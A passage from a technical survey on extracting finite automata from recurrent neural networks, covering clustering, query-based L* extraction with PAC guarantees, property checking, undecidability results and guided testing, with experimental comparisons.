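Clustering can also produce a WFA without L*. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) cluster the hidden vectors and count transitions much as Wang and colleagues did for DFAs. Zhang, Du and colleagues keep every destination with its probability, while Wang and colleagues kept only the most frequent one. Each state also gets a distribution over output labels, based on how often the network gave each label to the vectors in that cluster.

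The frequencies show how mixed a cluster is, but they do not separate the states inside it. If the eight vectors of the three-unit network were equally common, the WFA built from four clusters would give every string with an even number of 0s a 50% chance of acceptance, and all other strings zero. It would not track the number of 1s, which determines the real answer.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing each cluster with the one before it, so that a state covers two steps. They also estimate the number of clusters from the network's outputs. For each prefix, they record the most probable labels and their approximate probabilities, then count the distinct patterns and use that many clusters.

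On ten datasets from a next-symbol prediction competition, the automata extracted by the clustering method agreed with the network's top prediction 75% of the time on average, or 83% with pairing. The black-box PDFA algorithm of Weiss and colleagues reached 59% with its default settings. The clustering method was also faster, taking 54 seconds without pairing and 342 with it, compared with 427 for the black-box algorithm.

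In natural language, most words never occur in most states, which leaves gaps in the automaton's transitions. Small alphabets rarely cause this problem. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the median word occurs only twice in a news dataset with about 20,000 different words. It fills each gap with the transitions of the most similar word seen in that state. On a news classification task, this raised agreement to 77%, from 50% when the gaps were filled by treating all destinations as equally likely.

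Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, propose combining a WFA learned from outputs with a partition refined during extraction. They had not yet implemented this method. In the procedure as written, a string counts as a counterexample only if the WFA's output differs from both the network's and that of the partition's automaton. If the WFA and the partition's automaton give the same wrong output, the procedure misses the error, even though the network's output is available for comparison. Continuous outputs also pose the problem from the counting example, so the comparisons would need a tolerance.

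### Access and output type are separate choices

Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering the output probabilities instead of the hidden vectors, which requires no access to the network's internals. Wei and colleagues cluster only the output probabilities. Across 15 datasets, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between the two versions. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the test treated the two sets of scores as unrelated even though both came from the same networks. Large differences between datasets could therefore hide a consistent loss. On the ten competition datasets, switching to output probabilities lowered average agreement from 75% to 62% without pairing, and from 83% to 78% with pairing.

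Clustering outputs fails when two prefixes give the same output now but different outputs after the same continuation. For example, a language model might be trained on strings that begin with *a* or *b*, continue with five *c*'s, and end by repeating the first letter. Its hidden state has to store the first letter, but its next-symbol probabilities do not depend on that letter until it has read the last *c*. Clustering loses even more information for an acceptor, because the acceptor's labels can give only two clusters.

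Only some partition-based algorithms are limited to networks that accept or reject, and researchers have extended the approach to networks that output labels, probabilities or numbers. All partition-based methods do need access to hidden states, which they use to separate prefixes with matching outputs without trying continuations.

Black-box methods also vary in the type of automaton they extract. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) extracts weighted automata without looking inside the network. The L* method that Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine published in 2018 looks for counterexamples among random strings and works with any network architecture, but it extracts only DFAs.

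## How does extraction by queries alone work, and what does it guarantee?

A network can answer the membership queries of L* without access to its internals, but equivalence queries need a substitute. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) uses random testing, which Angluin suggested in 1987 for cases where nobody can compare the automaton's language with the target language exactly. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, the program draws random strings and compares the automaton's label for each one with the network's. Any string on which they disagree is a counterexample, and L* continues. If they agree on every string drawn, the program returns the automaton.

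### How many strings to test

The program draws its strings from a fixed distribution D. The error p of a hypothesis is the probability that it and the network disagree on a string from D. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the acceptable risk that the extracted automaton's error exceeds ε.

Suppose a hypothesis has an error above ε. Each random string then has a chance of more than ε of being a counterexample. The chance that r independent strings include no counterexample is below

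(1 − ε)^r ≤ e^(−εr).

If there were only one test, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings would be enough to keep this probability at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 strings.

But L* usually proposes several automata, and every test is another chance to accept a bad one. Ten tests with a risk of 1% each could have a total risk of nearly 10%. Mayr and Yovine's method therefore allows the i-th test a risk of only δ/2^i. Setting e^(−εr) ≤ δ/2^i and solving for r gives the sample size

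rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

The total risk is then at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which does not exceed δ however many tests there are. Each test needs new strings, because L* has already used the old ones to build the hypothesis.

For ε = δ = 0.01, the first test takes 530 strings and the tenth takes 1,154. All ten together take at most 8,423. Reducing δ to 0.0001 for more confidence adds only about 461 strings to each test, but reducing ε to 0.0001 for more precision multiplies every sample size by 100, so the first test then needs 52,984 strings.

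This is a PAC guarantee: the probability that the program returns an automaton with an error above ε is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the network's language isn't regular. It doesn't depend on L* either, because the argument uses only the labels from the two machines. An automaton extracted with k-means can therefore get the same guarantee if it is tested once, when finished, on 461 new strings. L* adds a way to repair an automaton that fails the test.

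The guarantee covers only strings drawn from D, so an automaton can pass and still be wrong about strings that D rarely produces.

### When the tests keep failing

L* eventually stops if the network's language is regular, but it may never stop on a network that counts brackets. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019), a master's thesis that extends the 2018 paper, describes the solution, Bounded-L*. The user sets a maximum number of states, a maximum length for the strings in membership queries, or both. The length limit helps because each query joins a prefix to a continuation, and both tend to get longer as counterexamples accumulate. When L* exceeds either limit, Bounded-L* returns the last automaton it built, even though it has failed its test.

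For any distribution and any ε, there is a DFA close enough to the network. Strings above some length have a total probability below ε, and a DFA can store the network's label for every string up to that length. But such a DFA may be far too large to build, so limits are still necessary even if ε and δ are loosened. Mayr also argues that limits would still be needed, but the reason given, that there may be no DFA close enough to the network, is not quite right.

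A failed test still provides information about the error. Suppose the last test used r strings and found k disagreements. If the true error were above some value ε′, the probability of exactly k disagreements would be less than

C(r, k) · e^(−ε′(r−k)),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

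Mayr concludes, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error is at most about ε*. For example, if the tenth test in the case above finds five disagreements among its 1,154 strings, ε* is about 3.1%, although the observed rate is 0.4%. The formula is loose because its derivation drops the very small factor p^k. A standard exact calculation for a single test gives an upper limit of about 1.1%. An automaton that narrowly fails may therefore be almost as good as one that passes.

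### Automata from imperfect networks

Mayr tested the method on LSTMs trained with strings from known automata. The table shows how often each network was wrong about its target language, the limits on extraction, and how many different automata repeated runs produced from the same network. All rows except the first used ε = δ = 0.05.

| Target | Network's error | Limits | Different automata | States |
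|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings ending in *a*, and the empty string | none found | none reached | 1 | 2 |
| A small test automaton | 43% | 10 states | 6 | 11–13 |
| The same automaton, other training data | 33% | strings of 12 symbols | 11 | 4–27 |
| Alternating bit protocol | 25% | strings of 5 symbols | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, strings of 16 symbols | 6 | 3–13 |

All 100 runs on the first network, with various values of ε and δ, recovered the target. In the second row, all 20 runs reached the limit of ten states, and the resulting automata have more than ten because the program checks the limit only after building an automaton. These automata disagreed with the network on less than 5% of test strings, so they described it well even though the network had barely learned its task. In the third row, all 20 runs reached the length limit, and every automaton had an error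 above 5%.

Runs on the same network can give different automata because the random strings determine which counterexamples L* receives. L* with a perfect teacher always returns the same minimal automaton, so if two runs disagree, at least one of their automata does not match the network. Repeating the extraction can therefore reveal errors. Mayr reports that two colleagues tried several rules for choosing among counterexamples, but none worked better than taking the shortest.

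The shop network made only one mistake in 16,000 test sequences, but Mayr found that it accepts a session in which a customer adds a product, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata rejected that session, so they did not reveal the flaw, even though they were close to the network overall.

### Checking one rule without a full model

Checking a rule, such as "no purchase with an empty cart", on an extracted automaton can give the wrong result, because the automaton may break the rule where the network obeys it, or the reverse. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this by learning only the overlap between the strings the network accepts and the strings the rule forbids. They run L* as before, but answer a membership query with 1 only if the network accepts the string and the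 rule forbids it. The rule can be any program that classifies strings as allowed or forbidden, including another network, and the set of allowed strings does not have to be regular.

If the automaton accepts nothing and has passed its test, the probability that a string drawn from D violates the rule is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it accepts any string, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only when some table entry is 1, and the string for that entry is a real violation.

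Mayr and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies logs from the Hadoop file system as normal or abnormal. On 33,600 test logs, the network never classified an abnormal log as normal. But every run of the checking method found sequences that the network classified as normal even though they contained symbols seen only in abnormal logs. The runs found their first such sequence within six seconds on average.

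Learning the overlap can also avoid false alarms. For a cruise controller that must not brake before it has accelerated, every run returned an empty overlap. When the researchers instead extracted automata for the whole network, five of the seven extractions that finished produced automata that accepted rule-breaking strings. The researchers then generated two million strings and found no rule-breaking string that both the network and one of these automata accepted.

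However, learning the overlap does not help find the first violation. L* starts by querying the empty string and each single symbol. If none of these is a violation, the first hypothesis rejects everything, and only the random test can refute it. Until that test finds a violation, the method is the same as plain random testing. L* becomes useful after that, when it builds an automaton that describes the violations as a group.

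In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) use the learned automaton to look for violations of a given rule. They learn the network's own language but stop as soon as they can determine whether the network obeys the rule.

1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A model checker searches for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the rule forbids.
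3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it, the program reports a violation and stops. Otherwise the hypothesis is wrong about the string, which goes back to L* as a counterexample.
4. If there is no such string, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts but the hypothesis rejects. If it finds one, it returns the string to L*. If not, it reports that the network obeys the rule.

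The fourth step tests for only one kind of disagreement, a string that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If no such string exists and the hypothesis satisfies the rule, then the network does too. The hypothesis can also accept many harmless strings that the network rejects, so it can be much simpler than an accurate model.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with plain random testing and with checking a fully extracted automaton. They ran 138 checks on 30 LSTMs, each limited to ten minutes.

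| Method | Checks that found a violation | Average length of violation | Average time | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 111 symbols | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Full automaton, then model checking | 30 | 7 symbols | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 11 symbols | 21 s | 28,318 |

Extracting a full automaton first was clearly the worst option. Those automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, and extraction took most of the time. The property-directed method and random testing were closer. Random testing found violations in more cases, and its longer average time may come mostly from the 16 checks in which it found none. If all 16 ran to the time limit, they account for about 70 seconds of the 92-second average. Its sample-size formula required about 16.6 million strings before it could report that a rule held,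 while the formula for the other two methods starts at about 16,600.

The stronger argument for the property-directed method is that the violations it finds are short and come with an automaton. In one case the violation was *abcee*, and the extracted automaton had a loop on *abce*. The researchers repeated *abce* up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network broke the rule every time. An automated search traced 81 of the 109 violations to similar loops, so most were examples of a recurring fault.

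### What the method requires

A query-only method does not need the network's weights, hidden states or training data. It works with any architecture, and nobody has to choose a number of clusters, pick a measure of distance, or make sure that a vector contains the network's complete state. It does make other assumptions:

- The alphabet is finite and known in advance. It should also be fairly small, since the L* table needs a row for every symbol after every prefix in S.
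- The user can submit any string, including strings unlike anything in the training data. An interface that refuses some inputs would leave gaps in the table.
- The same string always gets the same answer.
- The network starts from the same state for every string. Otherwise its answer could depend on earlier queries.
- The random strings come from a distribution that matters to the user.

The last assumption is easy to overlook because the formula for the sample size is the same for every distribution. Mayr and colleagues checked a network that detects the TATA-box, a short stretch of DNA that marks where a gene's transcription begins. They found no violation in about 106,000 generated strings of 50 letters, which puts the violation rate for such generated strings below 0.01%, but the rate on human DNA could be quite different.

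In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) draw test strings from the language model itself, so the guarantee covers the strings the model produces. But a model generates only strings it accepts, so comparing accept and reject labels can't reveal that a hypothesis accepts too many strings. For example, if the model generates only strings of 1s and the hypothesis accepts every binary string, their labels agree on every generated string. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore also compare which symbols can come next after each prefix. In the example, the hypothesis allows a 0 and the model doesn't, so a single generated string is enough to reveal the error. They prove that their extended version of L* runs in polynomial time if the set of strings the model can generate is regular.

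They also prove that membership queries alone are not enough to identify some families of DFAs in polynomial time, even when the answers include the possible next symbols. The difficulty is easiest to see with ordinary yes-or-no answers and a network that accepts only one string, a binary string of length 20. A DFA for it needs only 22 states, but there are over a million candidate strings, and every wrong guess gets the same answer. Random testing will probably miss the string too, in which case the method will return an automaton that rejects everything. The PAC guarantee still holds, because that one string adds almost nothing to the error unless D gives it a high probability.

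Other recent work removes the need for a finite alphabet. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts automata from networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as daily share prices. It uses register automata, which can store a few values and compare later inputs with them. Rounding the numbers to a few symbols would make an ordinary DFA possible, but it could hide whether one price was higher than another. One example is an automaton with four states and three registers that recognizes a rising market. The registers hold the last low, the last high and the previous price. The automaton accepts 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8 because each low is above the previous low and each high is above the previous high.

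Hong and colleagues replace L* with a search for a small register automaton that fits a sample of labelled sequences. Their program then compares the automaton with the network on new sequences. When the two agree on a sequence, it also checks whether a small change to that sequence would flip the automaton's output. If so, it runs the network on the changed sequence. If the network's output flips too, the program has found a real weakness in the network; otherwise it uses the changed sequence to improve the automaton. The guarantee covers both agreement and stability under small changes, but again only for the distribution the test sequences came from.

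### What wrong answers do to L*

If the goal is to recover the target language rather than the network's version of it, the network's mistakes are noise. L* cannot filter out this noise, so it adds states to reproduce it.

One wrong table entry can make the extracted automaton wrong, because it changes a prefix's row. The worked example with four states needed 27 labels. If 1% of answers were wrong at random, the chance of at least one wrong label among them would be 24%.

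The random tests also cause trouble when the network makes scattered mistakes. Suppose L* has found the correct automaton for the target language, but the network misclassifies a random 1% of strings. With ε = δ = 0.01, the correct automaton has only about a 0.5% chance of passing even the first test, because the network would have to classify all 530 strings correctly. L* will almost certainly receive a false counterexample and enlarge the automaton to fit it. This can go on indefinitely, because a regular language with independent random mistakes across all strings is, with probability 1, no longer regular.

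*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) examines whether L* can recover a DFA's language when some of the answers it receives are wrong. The researchers corrupted the answers of known DFAs in several ways and measured whether the learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the corrupted device was. L* removed much of the noise when the mistakes were random but did badly when they followed a pattern.

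This is probably because a small automaton has too few states to represent unrelated mistakes but can represent a pattern, at least in part. Neural networks' mistakes often follow patterns, as the loops found by Khmelnitsky and colleagues show, so L* is likely to reproduce a network's systematic mistakes. This makes the target language harder to recover, but someone studying the network wants those mistakes reproduced. The study tested corrupted DFAs, so its results may not carry over to trained networks.

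When answers vary between attempts, asking several times and taking the majority works only if each answer is right more than half the time. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times for each number. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong, so asking more times would make a wrong majority more likely.

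Their algorithm, CAPAL, instead allows for some disagreement when it compares two prefixes. If a fraction η of labels is wrong at random, two prefixes that belong to the same state still appear to differ on about 2η(1 − η) of their continuations, where exactly one of the two labels is wrong. With η = 5%, that is 9.5%. CAPAL assigns two prefixes to different states only if they disagree on clearly more continuations than this.

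The drawback is that two states that differ on only a few continuations look the same. Chen and colleagues use equivalence queries to separate such states, and their proof assumes that these queries always get correct answers. In their setting, a separate source, such as a driving simulator, can supply counterexamples. The assumption fails when the network is the only source of answers.

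## Which errors in an extracted automaton go unnoticed, and does inner access help find them?

If L* stops on a wrong automaton, the search has missed every string that would expose the error. For some kinds of networks, there is no general method for proving that the automaton is correct, even with access to the network's weights.

### What no algorithm can decide

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every PDFA and every language model with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whether the two give the same probability to every string. This holds even if the algorithm can read all the network's weights. ReLU units replace negative values with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof assumes that every weight and hidden value is an exact fraction, with as many digits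 as it needs.

The proof uses the fact that these networks can simulate any computer program. One hidden unit can store a string of bits of any length as a fraction, so that 101 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64. Another unit stays at 0 while the program runs and changes to 1 if the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this second unit to the output of a network whose alphabet has one symbol. While the unit is at 0, the network assigns a probability of 1/2 each to that symbol and the end marker. If the program stops, the probabilities change. A one-state PDFA that always assigns 1/2 to each matches the network if and only if the program never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

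Marzouk and de la Higuera prove a similar result for networks used as acceptors, where a network accepts each string whose total probability is at least c. No algorithm can always determine whether such a network accepts any of the strings that a given DFA accepts. Someone checking whether a network obeys a rule faces this question, with a DFA that accepts the forbidden strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera's results also settle a question they list as open, whether an algorithm can determine if the network and a DFA accept the same strings. If the DFA rejects everything, this amounts to determining whether the network accepts any string at all, which they show no algorithm can always do. A correct DFA always exists, because at most 1/c strings can reach the threshold, but no algorithm can always determine whether a given DFA is correct.

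An algorithm can solve an easier version of the problem, which is to determine whether two models differ by more than c on any string, if the probabilities of all strings add up to 1 in both models. It compares the two probabilities of each string in order and stops once the strings checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each model. No remaining string can have a probability above c in either model, so the models cannot differ by more than c on it. But this check ignores any disagreement about strings with probability below c in both models, which in a language model may be almost all strings.

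Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that the same check is NP-hard for strings up to a given length, even when the network stores each number in two bits, so a fast algorithm probably doesn't exist. However, the network in that proof ignores its input. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can have several next states for one symbol, so the proof does not cover deterministic automata.

The undecidability proof does not apply to real networks, because their fixed precision gives them finitely many states. But a hidden state of fifty 32-bit numbers can take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values, so an exhaustive comparison of the network with the automaton is possible only in theory.

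### When hidden vectors prove an automaton correct

A network may reach far fewer vectors than its precision allows. The three-unit network from the earlier examples reaches only eight. A program can find them all in 16 updates by starting from the first vector and applying both symbols to each new vector it reaches. The resulting eight-state table is correct for strings of any length. The 27 labels that L* collects from the same network are not enough to establish that correctness.

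The proof works because prefixes that lead to exactly the same vector must be equivalent. This rarely helps with GRUs and LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues judged the chance of two strings reaching the same vector too low to account for in their program.

A proof could also work with regions, but it would have to show that all the vectors in a region get the same label and that each symbol takes them all to the same next region. The extraction methods described so far check this only for the vectors they visit.

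### One string among a million

Labels are least informative for the language mentioned earlier that contains just one of the 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 symbols. Its smallest DFA has 22 states, one for each number of correct symbols read, from 0 to 20, and one for all inputs that don't match the start of that string.

Suppose L* proposes an automaton that rejects every string, and the random test draws only strings of 20 symbols. With ε = δ = 0.01, the automaton has a 99.95% chance of passing the first test, which is consistent with the PAC guarantee.

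Hidden states can make the same string easy to find. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, whose value is k/20 after k correct symbols and −1 after any mistake. A grid with 41 intervals between −1 and 1 puts each of these 22 values in its own region. The search that Omlin and Giles introduced tries both symbols from every region it reaches, so it finds the accepted string within 44 updates of the network. It succeeds because the hidden unit changes after every correct symbol, while the label changes only after the last one. (If the network also returned a score that rose with each correct symbol, a black-box method could use the score in the same way.)

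The refinement method of Weiss and colleagues would miss the string, even though it can read this unit. The network rejects the empty string, 0 and 1, so the search stops immediately, as in the earlier example with the fourth Tomita language. The 100 random strings the program then tries have at most ten symbols, so they cannot include the missed string.

If L* is given the accepted string as a counterexample, it finds 21 of the 22 states without reading the hidden unit. It still merges the start state with the state for failed strings, because both rows contain only 0s. The hypothesis therefore accepts a wrong first symbol followed by the whole 20-symbol string, but the network rejects this longer string. Uniformly random strings would almost never reveal this error. Refinement finds it if a split has separated the hidden values 0 and −1, because the search then continues past the wrong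 first symbol. Otherwise, the search stops at that symbol and misses the error.

### Brackets and email addresses

Weiss and colleagues compared refinement with random sampling as sources of counterexamples for L*. They extracted automata from two networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained to recognize balanced brackets with the letters *a* to *z* allowed anywhere. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, including some with brackets nested 11 deep. Each extraction had a limit of 400 seconds. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 uniformly random strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

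| Network | Search | Greatest nesting depth | Agreement with network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 94.19% |

Most of the counterexamples that refinement found were as simple as possible. They went from *))* to *(())*, then *((()))*, and so on, each one level deeper than the last. None took more than 14 seconds to find. The random sampler found only two counterexamples for the GRU and three for the LSTM, the last of them after 231.5 seconds.

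The sampler did poorly because random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain nested brackets. Among random strings of ten symbols, about one in 4,600 has exactly four brackets that form the pattern *(())*, ignoring any letters between them, and about one in 3 million has exactly six that form *((()))*.

Near the end of the GRU extraction, refinement also found a deeply nested string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The next hypothesis no longer described a bracket language of any depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to the deeply nested strings in its training data. The random sampler found no such mistakes.

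On simpler languages, random sampling with up to 1,000 strings per equivalence query extracted the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages and many of the randomly generated languages. It took about ten seconds for each Tomita language, while refinement took less than one second.

The other large difference appeared in an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses, made up of a name, an @ sign, a domain name and an ending such as *.com* or *.net*. The network made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Weiss and colleagues started the extraction with one address that the network accepts. Refinement then found, in less than four seconds each, that the network also accepts *25.net*, *5x.nem* and *2hs.net*, none of which contains an @ sign. The network correctly rejected other counterexamples, such as *9s.not*, that the hypothesis accepted.

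In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexample apart from the address it was given. The alphabet has 38 symbols, so only about one random string in 2 million ends in *.net*.

Refinement exposed the network's mistakes here but did not produce a useful automaton. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as expected by chance. L* then ran out of time while building the next one. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can describe what this network learned.

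### Tests built from the hypothesis

A black-box method can do better than uniformly random strings by using the current hypothesis to choose its tests, as Muškardin and colleagues did in 2022. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes the tests in detail. Each string has three parts:

1. a prefix that takes the hypothesis to a chosen state;
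2. a random string;
3. a continuation from a set that separates every pair of states in the hypothesis.

The program builds several tests for every state, so it also tests states that random strings seldom reach. The continuation at the end of each test helps check whether the network is in the state the hypothesis predicts. If it is in a different state, its label may differ from the hypothesis's.

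This procedure, called Random-W, needs less computation than the W-method it is based on, which Chow developed for testing software. The W-method replaces the random middle part with every string up to a certain length. Like the exhaustive test described earlier, it gives certainty only if we know the largest number of states the system could have. For a hypothesis with five states, a limit of 30 states and an alphabet of two symbols, it needs about 67 million middle parts, each combined with many prefixes and continuations.

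The single-string example shows why the guided version works. After L* has built 21 states, the hypothesis wrongly returns to its start state after any mistake. A random part of ten or more symbols almost always includes a mistake, and about half the time it leaves the hypothesis in a state other than the start state. One of the 20 separating continuations then leads the hypothesis to accept while the network rejects, so roughly one test in 40 is a counterexample. But guided tests don't help find the first accepted string. A hypothesis with one state has no other states to start from and no continuations that separate states, so each test is a random string.

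Muškardin compared guided tests against both refinement and PAC-style random tests. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and classified all their training and test strings correctly. Each extraction had a 500-second time limit. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton.

| Tomita language | Smallest DFA for the language | Refinement | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
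| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* never proposes an automaton with more states than the network's language requires, so if two automata extracted from the same network differ in size, the smaller one must misrepresent the network. This comparison shows that both refinement and random testing returned wrong automata for six of the seven networks. Some of those automata had exactly as many states as the target language needs, so they did not reveal the network's mistakes.

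Muškardin also uses an automaton's size as a measure of its accuracy, which is less reliable. The larger automaton separates more of the network's states but does not necessarily agree with the network on more strings. The table shows one representative run for each case, not an average. Refinement may also do better with other networks or settings. It stopped at two states for the seventh language in these experiments, but Weiss and colleagues used it to extract the correct automaton from their own network in under a second.

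A more direct experiment used guided tests to look for errors in automata that the other two methods had accepted. The networks had learned balanced brackets up to a limited depth. Refinement found the counterexamples *))* and *(())* in half a second and then accepted the next hypothesis, which Random-W refuted within five seconds. By contrast, Weiss and colleagues reached a depth of eight with the same original program that Muškardin used.

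The random tests also found two counterexamples, the second after 2,163 strings. The automaton then had to pass 6,685 more strings at Muškardin's settings of ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Random-W found an error in it after 15 tests, then five more counterexamples, each after 61 to 354 tests. These results are consistent with the PAC guarantee, which covered only uniformly random strings of 4 to 20 symbols.

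A second guided method did even better on brackets, needing between 1 and 14 tests for each counterexample. At each step, it usually picks a symbol that moves the hypothesis to a different state. In a bracket language, only the brackets do this, and a uniform choice among 28 symbols picks one only 7% of the time. The method uses the hypothesis to identify these symbols, but Muškardin chose the method because he knew how the language worked.

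### How much the missed errors matter

Once guided tests have found one of a network's mistakes, they tend to find others quickly. In a separate run on the third Tomita language, L* reached the correct five-state automaton after two counterexamples with both random and guided tests. Guided tests then took 1,428 strings to find one that the network misclassifies. The next six counterexamples took at most 124 strings each, because every new state gave the tests another place to start. By then the hypothesis had 431 states. Random tests took 33,929 strings to find the first mistake, then 20,143 and 30,111 to find the next two, and the hypothesis had 46 states when they stopped.

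The same figures suggest that the five-state automaton is wrong about only one random string in tens of thousands. Someone who wants a readable summary of the network might reasonably prefer it to the 431-state automaton, but finding inputs that the network misclassifies requires the larger automaton, or at least the counterexamples that produced it.

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report the same trade-off from a competition they won with this approach. For one network, they extracted an 18-state automaton that was wrong on 0.0002% of the organisers' hidden test strings. Stronger tests still found many counterexamples, and accounting for them made the automaton much larger. For another network, a 200-state automaton had an error rate of 0.12%, and a 7,708-state one had 0.075%. The larger automaton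 agreed with the network on every validation string the competitors had received, so those strings could not have revealed its remaining errors.

### Better access or better search?

Reading the hidden states seems to help in the experiments with brackets and email addresses, but some of refinement's advantage over random sampling may come from its use of the hypothesis. Random sampling uses neither the hypothesis nor the hidden states. Guided tests use the hypothesis without reading any hidden states, and they found errors that refinement had missed.

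These experiments show that the choice of test strings matters a great deal, but not how much inner access adds to a good choice. Measuring that would require running the same guided search with and without the hidden states, on the same networks and with the same time limit, and none of the experiments did this.

The two kinds of search could also be combined by running guided tests at the point where refinement now tries 100 random strings. Hidden states are likely to be most useful before the hypothesis has enough states to guide the tests, especially if the network's hidden vector changes long before its output does. The search would have to start with more than one region to benefit from this.

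## How can queries alone recover a model of probabilities?

Thresholding a language model's next-symbol probabilities turns it into an acceptor but discards most of what the model has learned about which strings are likely. Two methods use queries to build an automaton that keeps the probabilities. One adapts L*, and the other treats the table of answers as a matrix and factors it.

### Two kinds of automaton with probabilities

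In a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), each state has one next state for each symbol, as in a DFA. Each state also has a probability distribution over what comes next, which is either a symbol or the end marker $. The following PDFA has two states and starts in state 1.

| State | *a* | *b* | $ | Next on *a* | Next on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
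| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. For *ab*, the PDFA reads *a* with probability 0.5, moves to state 2, reads *b* with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.5. The product is 0.075.

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) can compute the same numbers. Its start vector is (1, 0) and its end vector is (0.1, 0.5), which holds the two stopping probabilities. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices for the two symbols are

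M_a = (0, 0.5; 0.2, 0) and M_b = (0.4, 0; 0, 0.3).

Multiplying the start vector by M_a gives (0, 0.5), and multiplying that by M_b gives (0, 0.15). Multiplying this by the end vector gives 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.

Every PDFA is a WFA whose vector never has more than one non-zero entry. Without that restriction, a WFA can compute functions that no PDFA can. Suppose a single hidden coin toss sets the probability that a string of *a*'s continues at each step to either 0.5 or 0.9. A WFA with two states can compute the probability of every string. The longer the string already is, the more likely it is that the toss set it to 0.9, so the probability of another *a* rises from 0.70 to 0.76, then 0.81, and keeps rising towards 0.9. A PDFA would need a separate state for each of these infinitely many values, but it has only finitely many states. However, a PDFA with one state that always gives 0.8 is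 never wrong by more than 0.1.

PDFAs are easier to read, and they process each symbol by looking up a table entry instead of multiplying by a matrix. Weiss and colleagues therefore chose them for the weighted version of L* they published in 2019.

### What goes in the table

For a language model, the obvious entry in the observation table is the probability of the whole string, meaning the prefix followed by the continuation. The two-state PDFA then has the following rows.

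| Prefix | True state | ε | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| *a* | 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| *aa* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The prefixes ε, *b* and *aa* lead to the same state, but their rows differ. The row for *b* is 0.4 times the row for ε, because its entries include the probability of the *b* already read. Every further *b* shrinks the row again, so ordinary L* would add states forever. Ignoring small differences would not help. A tolerance of 0.02 would merge *bbb* and *abbb*, which lead to different states, because all their entries are below 0.02.

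Weiss and colleagues use conditional probabilities instead. The entry for prefix p and continuation s is the probability of the last symbol of s, given p and the rest of s. The first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so each row begins with the network's next-symbol distribution. The rows for ε, *b* and *aa* are all (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The row for *a* is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so L* finds two states.

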